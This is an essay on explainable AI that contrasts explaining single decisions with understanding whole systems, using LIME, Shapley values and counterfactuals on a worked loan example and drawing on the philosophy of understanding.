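# Explanation and Understanding in Explainable AI

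## What is it to explain a decision, and what is it to understand a system?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs and workings of AI systems intelligible to people. It has two aims. One is to give reasons for a particular output, such as why a bank's scoring model refused an applicant's loan or why a classifier labelled a photograph a cat. The other is to help people understand how the system works, so that they have some idea what it will do with the next applicant or photograph. The aims differ first in what they explain, which philosophers call the explanandum. It is a single output in one case and a whole model in the other.

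Writers in the field often conflate explaining a decision with understanding a system, and loose vocabulary makes this easy. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) list seventeen terms that researchers use, often interchangeably and without definition, including explainability, interpretability, transparency, justification, insight and cause. Some of these terms refer to properties of a model, some to what people say about a model, and some to the mental states of those who hear it.

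### Black boxes and three kinds of opacity

A black-box model is one whose workings are opaque to the people who use it, are affected by it, or built it. They can follow its operation only through its inputs and outputs. The standard example is the deep neural network, which Fleisher (2022) describes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* as layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the results, and sends its own signal if the total is high enough. In symbols, unit j computes the sum of w<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>i</sub> over its inputs i and compares it with a threshold θ<sub>j</sub>. A training procedure adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake on its training examples, and by the time Fleisher wrote, some networks had hundreds of billions of connections. Each step is elementary arithmetic,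 but the network is hard to understand because there are so many steps and no person chose them.

Complexity of this sort is only one source of opacity. Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine Thinks*, distinguished three: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms themselves. Secrecy arises when a company treats its code as a trade secret, as the owners of several social-media recommendation algorithms and of some software that recommends criminal sentences do. Technical illiteracy affects people who could see the code if they asked but would not understand it. Complexity makes a system opaque even to its developers, who know how the units function, how they connect and which procedure set the weights, but cannot say what a given layer contributes or why the network is reliable at its task. Fleisher borrows the term "link uncertainty"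 from the philosopher Sullivan for part of this problem, which is that nobody knows which features of the world the model's components track. He adds that finding out might not help much, since those features could look arbitrary to a human being.

These sources of opacity call for different remedies. A change in the law can end secrecy, and plainer wording or some teaching can reduce illiteracy. Complexity is a separate problem, because a company that published every weight of its network would still not know why the network gave the answers it did. Most technical work in XAI addresses complexity. An account of the model that only a specialist can follow may solve that problem without helping the loan applicant understand the decision.

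For this reason Sokol and Flach object to dividing models into black boxes and those that are not. They place models on a continuous spectrum, where a model's position depends partly on the observer's background knowledge and mental capacity. The type of model does not determine its position either. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton as saying that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, although decision trees have a reputation for clarity.

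### Two aims in one programme

DARPA, the research agency of the United States Department of Defense, included both explaining decisions and understanding systems in its explainable AI programme from the start. It formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it for four years from 2017, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021). An earlier account by Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), gives the agency's definition of an explainable AI system as one that can give its user the rationale for what it did, show its strengths and weaknesses, and leave the user with an understanding of how it will behave in the future. A rationale explains an output that already exists, but to know how the system will behave, the user also needs some understanding of outputs it has not yet produced.

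Gunning and Aha describe two users with different needs. An intelligence analyst who receives a recommendation from a data-analysis system needs to know why it picked out a particular activity for further investigation. An operator about to send an autonomous vehicle along a route needs to understand the system's decision-making well enough to use it properly on later missions. The programme's evaluation scheme also separated these needs. Under the user's mental model, meaning a person's picture of how the system works, it listed understanding individual decisions and understanding the overall model as separate items, along with predicting what the system will do and knowing how to intervene. It listed the user's satisfaction with the explanation under a different heading.

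The programme linked these aims by assuming that the system's explanation improves the user's mental model, and that the better mental model improves performance and makes trust more appropriate. Each of these links could fail, and the programme planned experiments with and without explanations to test them. There was already some reason for doubt. Gunning and Aha recall that the logic-based AI systems of earlier decades could print a trace of every inference they had made. These traces accurately recorded how an output came about, but users still didn't get the understanding they needed.

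### What kinds of explanation there are

One way to avoid opacity is to use an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for people to read directly, such as a short decision tree, a list of rules or a linear formula. If a bank's whole procedure is to refuse any applicant whose debts exceed half of her income, the rule both gives the reason for each refusal and shows how the system works. The usual objection is that such models predict less well. Gunning and Aha illustrate this trade-off with a graph on which deep learning has the best performance and the worst explainability, but they describe the graph as notional, and it plots no measurements. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin replies, as Fleisher reports, that simple models are about as accurate as neural networks for many uses. Many developers still think neural networks do much better at tasks such as translation and visual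 recognition.

Where developers keep the black-box model, they turn to post hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account after the fact and leaves the model unchanged. The method may build a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the black-box model and that people can study in its place. The surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match those of the original. The account given to the user can take several forms. A feature attribution lists input features with a number for how much each contributed to the output, such as a large negative number for debt and a small positive one for salary. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that the applicant would have received the loan with 5,000 less debt.

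Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output and its near neighbours, such as the same application with a slightly different salary. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. This distinction corresponds only loosely to the one between giving reasons and understanding, because a person can read a global explanation and still not understand the model. For example, a surrogate model with four hundred rules may be faithful to the original in every case but too complex for its reader to grasp.

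### Causes and justifications

When the applicant asks why the bank refused her, she may want to know what caused the refusal or what justifies it. The technical methods just described deal with causes. A justification consists of the considerations that make a decision right or acceptable. Fleisher argues that institutions that deprive people of a loan, a job or their freedom owe them a justification, which he also calls a normative explanation.

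Fleisher uses the loan example to show how the two senses connect. Suppose the bank says that the applicant's income was too low, which indicated a risk of default. This has the form of a justification, but Fleisher holds that it is a genuine one only if low income really drove the decision and the applicant can understand what she is told. On his view, then, a bank that offers a justification also makes a claim about causes, which can be false.

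Explaining what caused a decision is different from justifying it. If the model gave heavy weight to the applicant's race, a report of this is a correct causal explanation but doesn't justify the decision. Fleisher counts revealing that a decision has no good justification among the uses of explanation methods. A bank can also give a justification that doesn't explain the decision. Suppose it cites the applicant's income, which was low enough to warrant refusal under its own policy, but the output depended on the applicant's postcode and income played no part. The bank's account then lacks what researchers call faithfulness, a correspondence between the stated reasons and what actually produced the output.

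DARPA's programme blurred this distinction. Its definition refers to a system's "rationale", which could mean either thing, and its evaluation scheme describes an explanation as something that "justifies" the system's recommendation. Gunning and Aha illustrate the kind of explanation they hoped for with a picture of a cat and the statement that it has fur, whiskers and claws. Those features are excellent grounds for calling an animal a cat, but we would have to examine the network to find out whether its output depended on them.

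### Knowing why and understanding why

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, begin their account of understanding by contrasting it with knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a person who knows that it is raining but knows very little about why, what rain consists of, or when it will stop. Knowledge can be isolated in this way, whereas understanding something typically means seeing how it connects with other things.

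Páez applies the contrast to causes. He imagines a person who has often heard from serious news media that greenhouse gases are warming the earth, but has never thought about the mechanism. In Páez's judgement, this person knows why the earth is warming without understanding why. He could not say what would happen to global temperatures if all human activity ceased, or what effect an eruption as large as Krakatoa's in 1883 would have. The loan applicant can be in the same position. She has been told, and correctly believes, that her debts were too high, but she has no idea whether she would have got the loan after paying off half of them, or whether a higher salary would have made up for the debt.

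She lacks understanding-why, which means grasping why one particular thing is so. Objectual understanding has a larger object. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes the two by sentence form, "I understand why the house burnt down" versus "I understand politics", and cites the philosopher Stephen Grimm's description of the object as a system whose parts depend on one another in various ways. Objectual understanding of the bank's model would include seeing how income, debt and length of employment work together across all kinds of applicants.

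Both definitions use the word "grasping", which is a metaphor. Most accounts explain it in terms of what a person who grasps something can do. *Explicating objectual understanding* describes grasping a theory as being "able to make use of it", and experimenters have built on the same idea by testing what users can do after an explanation. Fleisher offers a fuller condition. A person understands why something is so if she accepts an explanation of it and can exploit and manipulate the information it contains about causal patterns. For causal patterns, he relies on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X is a cause of Y if an intervention that changes X alone, without separately disturbing whatever lies between X and Y, changes Y across a variety of circumstances. Fleisher intends his condition only as a sufficient one, so it leaves open whether a person could come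 to understand a system without any explanation.

Páez argues that nobody can understand a model's decision without some objectual understanding of the model. Following Grimm, he treats understanding-why as objectual understanding on a small scale. He compares this to global warming, where someone who knows nothing of the atmosphere's structure and chemistry cannot answer what-if questions. Baumberger, in *Types of understanding*, denies that either kind of understanding reduces to the other. If Páez is right, a bank cannot bring an applicant to understand her refusal by giving her only the reason for it. However, his argument does not show that she needs much more, since a person may be able to answer a few what-if questions about her own case and none about anybody else's.

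A shallower kind of understanding may be enough for some purposes. Sokol and Flach illustrate it with a light switch. Someone with a functional understanding knows that flipping the switch lights the bulb, which is all she needs to operate it. Someone with a structural understanding knows that the switch closes an electrical circuit, and can apply this knowledge to circuits she has never seen.

Each kind of understanding also raises the question of whether it requires truth. Knowledge is factive, which means that nobody can know what is false. Most philosophers think understanding-why is factive too, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Duncan Pritchard's example of a man who believes that an arsonist burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. His explanation may satisfy him completely, but he does not understand why his house burned down. Páez responds with the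 example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. The theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that this alone prevents the engineer from understanding the collapse. The two examples are compatible, because the man is wrong about the cause of the fire, while the engineer may be right about the cause of the collapse and only slightly wrong in the theory behind it. Philosophers are more lenient about objectual understanding, because a rule against all false beliefs would disqualify an expert for one mistake on a minor point.

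An explanation is something one party gives to another, while understanding is a state of the person who receives it. A reviewer can check an explanation's truth, length and completeness without involving a recipient. But someone has to examine the recipient to find out whether the explanation produced understanding, so Gunning and Aha insist on experiments with human users, even if an automatic measure would be more convenient.

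Understanding also comes in degrees, whereas an explanation is either received or not. In Fleisher's example, a climate scientist understands better than a layperson why wildfires have become more frequent, but a layperson who has heard her talk about temperature and drought still understands it to some degree. *Explicating objectual understanding* names three respects in which the degree can vary: how well the person grasps the theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the person is in relying on it. An applicant who has become skilled at working with a mistaken account of the bank's model would have a good grasp of a theory that fits the facts badly. How much understanding is enough depends on who is asking and for what purpose. Fleisher builds this into his definition, on which a model is interpretable for a given person only if that person can understand it to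 a sufficient degree. The same model may therefore be interpretable for the bank's engineer but not for the applicant.

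## What does an explanation of a single decision tell its recipient?

An explanation of a single decision can be true and still leave its recipient with a wrong idea of how the system decides. For example, a hypothetical lender approves applicants with two or more years in their job if their income minus their debt is at least 20 thousand. It approves all others only if the difference is at least 40 thousand. Ana has been in her job for one year, earns 35 thousand and owes 20 thousand. The difference, 15 thousand, is below both thresholds, so the lender refuses her.

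Suppose the rule is inside a black-box model and Ana sees only what an explanation method produces. The three dominant methods in the field are LIME, Shapley-value attribution and counterfactual explanation. They give Ana different explanations, partly because they are designed to answer different questions. From here on, all sums of money in the example are in thousands.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which builds a surrogate model that only has to imitate the black-box model near one input. This can work if the decision boundary is roughly straight near that input, even when the whole boundary is too complicated to describe.

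LIME first makes thousands of altered copies of the input. For a text, these are copies with some words missing, and for a photograph, copies with some patches greyed out. It runs each copy through the black-box model and records the output. It then gives each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original, and fits a linear model to the recorded outputs. The coefficients of that linear model are the feature attribution. Formally, the explanation of an input x is the solution to

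ξ(x) = argmin<sub>g ∈ G</sub> L(f, g, π<sub>x</sub>) + Ω(g)

where f is the black-box model, G is a family of simple models, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features with a non-zero coefficient. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, π<sub>x</sub>) = Σ π<sub>x</sub>(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π<sub>x</sub>(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is a simplified description of it (for a text, which words are present), and D measures distance. The number σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, so when σ is small, only the nearest copies affect the result.

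The user chooses the value of σ in the objective, and in Ana's case the explanation depends heavily on it. The table shows the effect of σ in a simplified version of the method, where debt stays at 20, approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and every copy inside the neighbourhood has equal weight.

| Incomes sampled | Years in job sampled | Weight per thousand of income | Weight per year in job | Variation the linear model accounts for |
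|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 to 39, in steps of 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | no variation |
| 25 to 45, in steps of 5 | 0 to 2 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 40% |
| 5 to 65, in steps of 5 | 0 to 4 | 0.019 | 0.092 | 62% |

In the narrowest neighbourhood, the model rejects every copy, so all the weights are zero and Ana would learn that nothing mattered. In the middle one, a year in the job is worth as much as 10 of income, and in the widest, about 5. Under the lender's actual rule, a second year in the job lowers the income Ana needs by 20, and further years don't lower it any more. No linear model of this kind can express that rule, because it has to give every year the same value at every income.

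Choosing the neighbourhood where the linear model fits best doesn't help, because in this example that is the widest one, which includes many applicants quite unlike Ana. *s-LIME* (2022) reports a similar conflict in a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on wine data. LIME's standard software sets the width at 0.75, with no stated reason, and at a width of 0.1 it returned only zeros.

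Other results also raise doubts about the choice of width. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), a mathematical analysis of LIME for data in tables, finds that a coefficient can change sign as the width varies, so the same feature can count for an applicant at one width and against her at another. It recommends large widths to keep the coefficients from vanishing, but these also make the explanation less local. *Regional Explanations* (2026) tested a random forest on a German credit dataset of 1,000 applicants and 20 features, and found that a slight change in width could change the coefficients considerably.

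Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, compare the problem to a driver asking which way is north. Pointing north is a good answer if she is going a short distance, but on a longer trip the road may double back, and she would do better to look for the motorway. On this view, the right width depends on what Ana wants to do with the answer, which is not among LIME's inputs.

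Some critics object that a linear surrogate is too unlike the original model to explain it at all. Fleisher answers by comparing surrogates to idealized models in science. Ana's difficulty is more basic, since three surrogates built by the same method give conflicting results for her case.

### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from the part of game theory that deals with dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. In SHAP the features take the place of the people, and the model's output is what has to be divided. The share of feature i is its Shapley value:

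φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ F∖{i}</sub> [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and S is a coalition, which is any set of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have the applicant's own values. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the coalition. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. In effect, we reveal the applicant's features one at a time, note the change in output when feature i appears, and average that change over every possible order.

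Most models cannot run with features missing, so SHAP uses the model's average output given the features already known. In practice, this means drawing the other values from a set of background data. The calculation is easier to follow with a single reference applicant, Ben, who has an income of 45, a debt of 20 and three years in his job. The difference between his income and debt is 25, and the lender approves him.

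Ben's output is 1 and Ana's is 0, and we replace his values with hers one at a time. Their debts are equal, so replacing the debt changes nothing. If we replace income first, the applicant has an income of 35 and three years in the job, and the lender refuses. Replacing tenure (the time in the job) afterwards makes no further difference. If we replace tenure first, the applicant has an income of 45 and one year in the job, and the lender also refuses. Replacing income then changes nothing. For income, the coalitions in the formula are the empty set, debt alone, tenure alone, and debt with tenure, which contribute ⅓ × (−1), ⅙ × (−1), ⅙ × 0 and ⅓ × 0, for a total of −½. Tenure also gets −½ and debt gets 0, so the values add up to −1, the whole gap between Ben's output and Ana's.

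These figures show that tenure played a part, but Ana can't tell from them whether she needs to change one thing or two. If a different lender approved anyone with either Ben's income or Ben's tenure, Ana's Shapley values would again be −½ and −½. Either change alone would be enough for that lender, while the real rule requires both.

The result also depends on the reference applicant. If we replace Ben with someone who has an income of 70, a debt of 20 and three years in the job, then cutting the tenure to one year never matters, because a difference of 50 between income and debt is enough without the longer tenure. Income now gets −1 and tenure gets 0. An applicant who receives Shapley values therefore needs to know whom she is being compared with.

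Lundberg and Lee base their case for the method on a proof that, among methods that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three properties. The attributions must add up to the model's output (local accuracy), absent features must get zero (missingness), and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its attribution must not fall (consistency). They also show that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values if a particular weighting formula replaces its rule-of-thumb choices, so σ no longer has to be chosen. But the proof assumes some way of filling in the absent features, so it does not settle whether Ben or the richer applicant is the right comparison for Ana.

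### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues propose counterfactual explanations as a way to avoid describing the model's internal logic. Their method looks for an altered input x′ that is as close as possible to the original x and gives the desired output y′:

argmin<sub>x′</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the search raises λ until the output is close enough to the desired one. The second term, d, is the distance between the two inputs. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggest summing the absolute changes in all the features, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of its values from their median. The division makes a change in income comparable to a change in years of employment. Using absolute changes tends to leave most features as they were,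 which keeps the statement short.

For Ana, one such statement is "With an income of 60, you would have got the loan." This is true, since 60 minus 20 is 40. Raising her income is also the only change to a single feature that works. More years in the job would leave her difference at 15, which is too low for anyone, and paying off her whole debt would raise it only to 35. A lender that prefers the shortest explanation will therefore mention only income, and her time in the job will look irrelevant. But she would also have got the loan with an income of 40 and two years in her job. From both statements together, Ana could work out that the second year lowers the income she needs by 20.

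The scale determines which of the two changes is smaller. If the median absolute deviations are 10 for income and two years for tenure, the change in income alone has a distance of 2.5 and the combined change has a distance of 1. If they are 15 and half a year, the distances are about 1.7 and 2.3, so the change in income alone is smaller. The explanation Ana receives therefore depends partly on the lender's other applicants.

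The experiments of Wachter and colleagues show the same sensitivity. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year marks from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then searched for changes to each of five students' data that would make the predicted mark average. With an unscaled distance, the search mostly changed the grade average, in one case to the impossible value of −1.6. With their preferred distance, it changed the exam score instead. It also changed the race of both black students to white, but didn't change the race of any of the three white students. They conclude that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the prediction depended on race, but that the absence of such a change doesn't show that race was irrelevant. The same reasoning applies to Ana's tenure.

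Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, adds that different counterfactuals for the same decision can contradict each other. Ana's two do not, but anyone who had seen only the one about income would expect the lender to refuse Ben, because his debt is the same as Ana's and his income is 45, well short of 60. The lender approves him. Ana's income counterfactual was true for a person with one year in her job, but it didn't state that condition. Ben's own counterfactuals would have revealed it, because he would not have got the loan with one year in his job, whereas a change in tenure alone could not reverse Ana's result.

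Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, would say that the explanation is unfinished at this point. They call an explanation successful if the recipient's mental model is coherent, meaning that further observations of the system do not contradict it. A contradiction such as Ben's approval is then a reason to revise the mental model, and they think explanation should ideally go back and forth until no contradictions turn up. This is a sensible account of how an engineer learns about a model, since she can try as many cases as she likes. But a loan applicant normally sees only her own file and may never encounter the case that would correct her mental model.

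None of this refutes Wachter and colleagues, who designed counterfactuals to help people act on a decision or contest it without having to understand the model. They acknowledge that counterfactuals may be insufficient when it matters how the system works.

### Explanation in everyday life

People, too, leave out most of the causes when they explain things to one another. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and argued that XAI should learn from it. One of his main findings is that everyday explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened usually wants to know why P happened rather than Q, even if she doesn't mention Q. Another is that they are selective. People pick a few causes from many, with some bias.

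*Explainable AI* (2017), a short companion to the survey, describes contrast as an opportunity for the field. It cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the explainer needs to know only how the two cases differ. If Ana asks why she was turned down when Ben was not, a good answer mentions income and tenure but leaves out debt, which is the same for both. If she compares herself with someone who earns 60 but is otherwise like her, the answer is income alone. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) accordingly finds that the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues reflect Miller's principles of everyday explanation.

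Miller's survey gives good reason to think that Ana will find a counterfactual natural and easy to understand. It gives much less reason to think that she will be able to predict the next case, since a contrastive answer is easy because the explainer can ignore everything the two cases share. Miller also stresses that explanation is social. In a conversation, Ana could ask whether staying in her job for another year would help, but she can't do that if all she gets is a standard letter.

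### Assumptions behind the advice

The lender selects what the letter includes. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines what a lender has to assume when it does so. One assumption is that a person can change the feature in question while everything else stays the same. Suppose Ana applies again a year later, with two years in her job and her income and debt unchanged. The lender refuses her and tells her, correctly, that an income of 40 would have been enough. She finds a new job that pays 45, but changing jobs resets her tenure to zero. She now needs a difference of 40 and has only 25, so the lender refuses her again, even though her income is higher than the figure it gave her.

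An explanation can also overstate the change a person needs to make. When Ana first applied, the lender told her that she needed 25 more income, but she would have got the loan if she had waited a year and received a rise of 5. Barocas and colleagues illustrate both problems with the same two features, income and length of employment. The harm comes from features that the explanation leaves out, because an applicant who doesn't know that length of employment counts has no reason to protect it.

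A second assumption concerns the common scale. Barocas and colleagues describe one lender whose data make a year in the job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor whose data make it equivalent to $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for a particular applicant to earn the money or stay in the job for the year. They argue that this difficulty would be a better measure, but it differs from person to person, and a lender could learn it only by collecting far more information about people's lives. Also, if a decision depended largely on race, a search for the easiest change could leave race out and lead the applicant to believe that the outcome had been within her control.

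Lenders also tend to assume that the advice concerns only the loan. An applicant may have a good reason to leave her job, such as better health insurance, regardless of the effect on her credit.

Finally, the advice assumes that the model stays the same, rewards every step in the recommended direction, and has only two possible outputs. Lenders retrain their models regularly. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long does worse. And a lender sets an interest rate as well as saying yes or no, so it can choose whether to tell an applicant how to get a cheap loan or an expensive one. As a partial remedy, Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender promise the loan to anyone who meets the stated terms within a certain time. This would protect Ana against a change of model, though she still wouldn't know how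 the model works.

Showing her several counterfactuals, or letting her try out changes herself, would help more. Barocas and colleagues point out that this eventually reveals the model, and that firms that want to protect their models are unlikely to agree to it.

### From single cases to a general fault

The best argument for local explanations is that they can reveal a problem with the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94 per cent accuracy on posts held back for testing. LIME's explanation of how it classified one post showed that the result depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the data, which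 the accuracy score did not reveal.

They also tested whether people notice such faults. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it labelled an animal a wolf if the bottom of the picture showed snow or a light background, and a husky otherwise. Twenty-seven graduate students, who had all taken at least one graduate machine learning course, each saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that had counted towards the prediction, and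 answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so part of the change may have come from thinking about the question again. Even so, the rise from 12 to 25 is large, and the students had learned something about the model as a whole from explanations of individual outputs.

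This was easier than Ana's case for several reasons. The students saw ten explanations, including two of errors, and knew from their training what a spurious correlation is. Most importantly, the classifier's fault was its reliance on a single feature that had the same effect in every picture. The lender's rule has no such feature, because the effect of tenure depends on income and debt. Someone who saw only cases like Ana's could read any number of one-feature counterfactuals without learning that tenure mattered.

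The choice of cases people see therefore matters a great deal. Ribeiro and colleagues devised a procedure for picking a small set of examples whose explanations cover as many of the important features as possible with little repetition. They tested it on people recruited online who had no expertise in machine learning. Participants had to choose between the faulty newsgroup classifier and a version trained on cleaned data. The faulty classifier had scored higher on the original test posts, but on a new collection of web pages it was right 57.3 per cent of the time, compared with 69.0 per cent for the cleaned version. Participants saw explanations for at most six documents. Most chose the better classifier, and they did so considerably more often with the selected examples than with random ones.

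## Does understanding an AI system require an explanation of it?

The students who worked out that a classifier relied on snow had explanations to look at. Philosophers of science disagree about whether people can come to understand something without an explanation of it, and the answer affects what XAI should try to produce.

### Other routes to understanding

Páez quotes three philosophers who tie understanding to explanation. Wesley Salmon held that understanding results from our ability to construct scientific explanations. Michael Strevens holds that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. Kareem Khalifa goes furthest, claiming that a theory of how people know scientific explanations would contain everything philosophers need to say about scientific understanding. If these philosophers are right, XAI researchers have to find correct explanations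 and get people to grasp them, but don't need a separate theory of understanding.

In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, Peter Lipton considers several things explanations might provide, including reasons for belief, familiarity, unification and knowledge of causes. Elsewhere, as Páez reports, he argued that people can also learn about causes by observing, experimenting and handling things, and that what they learn often remains unspoken. For example, Mars sometimes appears from the earth to move backwards for a few weeks. Someone who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can see that this happens when the earth overtakes Mars, even if she couldn't put it into words.

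Catherine Elgin adds examples and deliberately inaccurate models to the list. The worked examples in a logic textbook show a student how a rule operates, and she gradually learns to apply it to new problems. A subway map distorts the distances between stations, but passengers can find their way with it because it has the right lines, stops and connections. Henk de Regt ties understanding more closely to explanation, but he treats understanding as a skill. In his view, a student understands global warming only when she can use a theory or model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect.

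Someone who thinks understanding requires an explanation can reply that the person watching the orrery has grasped one, although she cannot state it. This reply works only if an explanation can be something other than a set of statements. Páez objects to using the word that broadly. He argues that if anything that helps people understand a model counts as an explanation, the term no longer has a definite meaning. A weaker position accepts other ways of gaining understanding but judges them by how closely the result matches what someone would understand from knowing a correct explanation.

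All sides could test the person watching the orrery in the same way, by asking her what Mars would appear to do if it moved faster. Their disagreement matters for XAI mainly if correct explanations of black-box models are impossible, because the traditional view would then imply that nobody can understand these models at all.

### Páez's three reasons

Páez argues that explanations of AI systems are impossible in most cases, at least in the sense of "explanation" that philosophers of science have traditionally used. He gives this as one of three reasons for XAI to aim directly at understanding. The other two are that audiences differ and that explanations do not guarantee trust.

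In science, an explanation has to be true. Otherwise we would have to accept that phlogiston, which chemists once believed burning materials released, explains fire. According to Páez, nobody can meet this requirement for a specific decision of a deep neural network. Developers introduce randomness when they select data and train the network. Even someone who examined the training data, the structure and every weight could not trace a success or failure to a particular path through the layers. He accepts that people can give a true account of a network's general design, but this would not explain any one decision.

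Páez contrasts users of AI with novices in science, who become experts by mastering the best available explanations. Nobody expects doctors and parole officers who use a black-box model to become computer scientists. He complains that researchers often build explanatory models that suit themselves instead of these users. This is a good reason to fit an account to its reader, but we can fit explanations to readers too, so the point doesn't favour understanding over explanation.

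Páez imagines a user who may not trust a model even though it is consistently accurate, she has a clear post hoc explanation of its behaviour, and she understands it as well as anyone could. Trusting a model means deciding to act on its output, and that decision depends on her goals, her resources and how much risk she is willing to take. This is plausible, but it is as much an objection to understanding as to explanation, since she has both. Páez's case for replacing explanation with understanding therefore rests mostly on the claim that true explanations are unattainable.

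### What a person who knows every weight lacks

A company that runs a neural network has a complete record of its weights. That record seems to provide complete causal knowledge of how the network turns an input into an output, so it is a good test of Páez's claim.

Suppose that the lender who refused Ana had put its rule into a tiny neural network with three hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. Each sends a signal of 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, with money again in thousands:

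h<sub>1</sub> = 1 if years in job ≥ 2

h<sub>2</sub> = 1 if income − debt ≥ 20

h<sub>3</sub> = 1 if income − debt ≥ 40

The output unit approves the loan if h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> + h<sub>3</sub> ≥ 2. Ana has one year in her job and a difference of 15, so all three signals are 0 and the network refuses her. Ben has three years and a difference of 25, so the first two signals are 1 and the network approves him.

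These numbers are a complete and true account of both decisions. A reader who thinks about them for a few minutes can see how the lender decides, for example that a second year in the job halves the difference an applicant needs. A list of weights and thresholds can therefore be an explanation and produce understanding.

The same kind of list for a large network is also true, but no one can work through it. If a network uses each of a hundred billion connections once to produce an output, a person doing one multiplication per second would need more than 3,000 years to calculate that output by hand. A computer can do the arithmetic, so an engineer can change Ana's income or any other input, run the network again and read the new output. In a sense, then, the engineer can answer every what-if question about Ana. But she has to run the network each time, and she doesn't know what the answers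 have in common.

She lacks a description of the network that is short enough to keep in mind and still gives the right answers in new cases. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, describes a line of research that treats understanding as compression in roughly this sense. On that view, a person who understands something has a compact representation of its structure from which they can recover the relevant facts, not just a long list of those facts. *Stop comparing spells* (2026), a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, makes the related point that a deep network's computation is precisely defined, but people cannot read the reasoning in it.

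The engineer may also lack the words for such a description. Bankers already have a name for what each hidden unit in the lender's network responds to, but a unit in a large network may respond to a combination of features that matches no human concept.

This case is a problem for the view that understanding why something happens is simply knowing its cause. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, traces that view back at least to Aristotle. The engineer knows every cause inside the network, including every weight, but understands very little about its decisions. Strevens's version handles the case better because it requires her to grasp the explanation as well as have it. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, where they say that the complete model and its training data might amount to a complete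 explanation that no human could comprehend.

Páez's claim therefore needs a correction. True explanations of a large network's decisions exist, and the company that runs it can print them out, but a true explanation that a person can grasp may be unattainable. Randomness in training doesn't change this, because the weights are fixed after training. Páez himself writes at one point in *Axe the X in XAI*, a later book chapter, that a trained network does not behave stochastically.

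### Do theories of scientific explanation apply to neural networks?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes. One of the theories they apply to neural networks is Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, in which we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. If we replace one of the laws with a hundred smaller ones that together imply it, the explanation is harder to follow, but the deduction is still valid. They explain why a network gave an image a certain label by deducing the label from all the network's weights, which take the place of the laws, and the image's input values, which are the particular facts.

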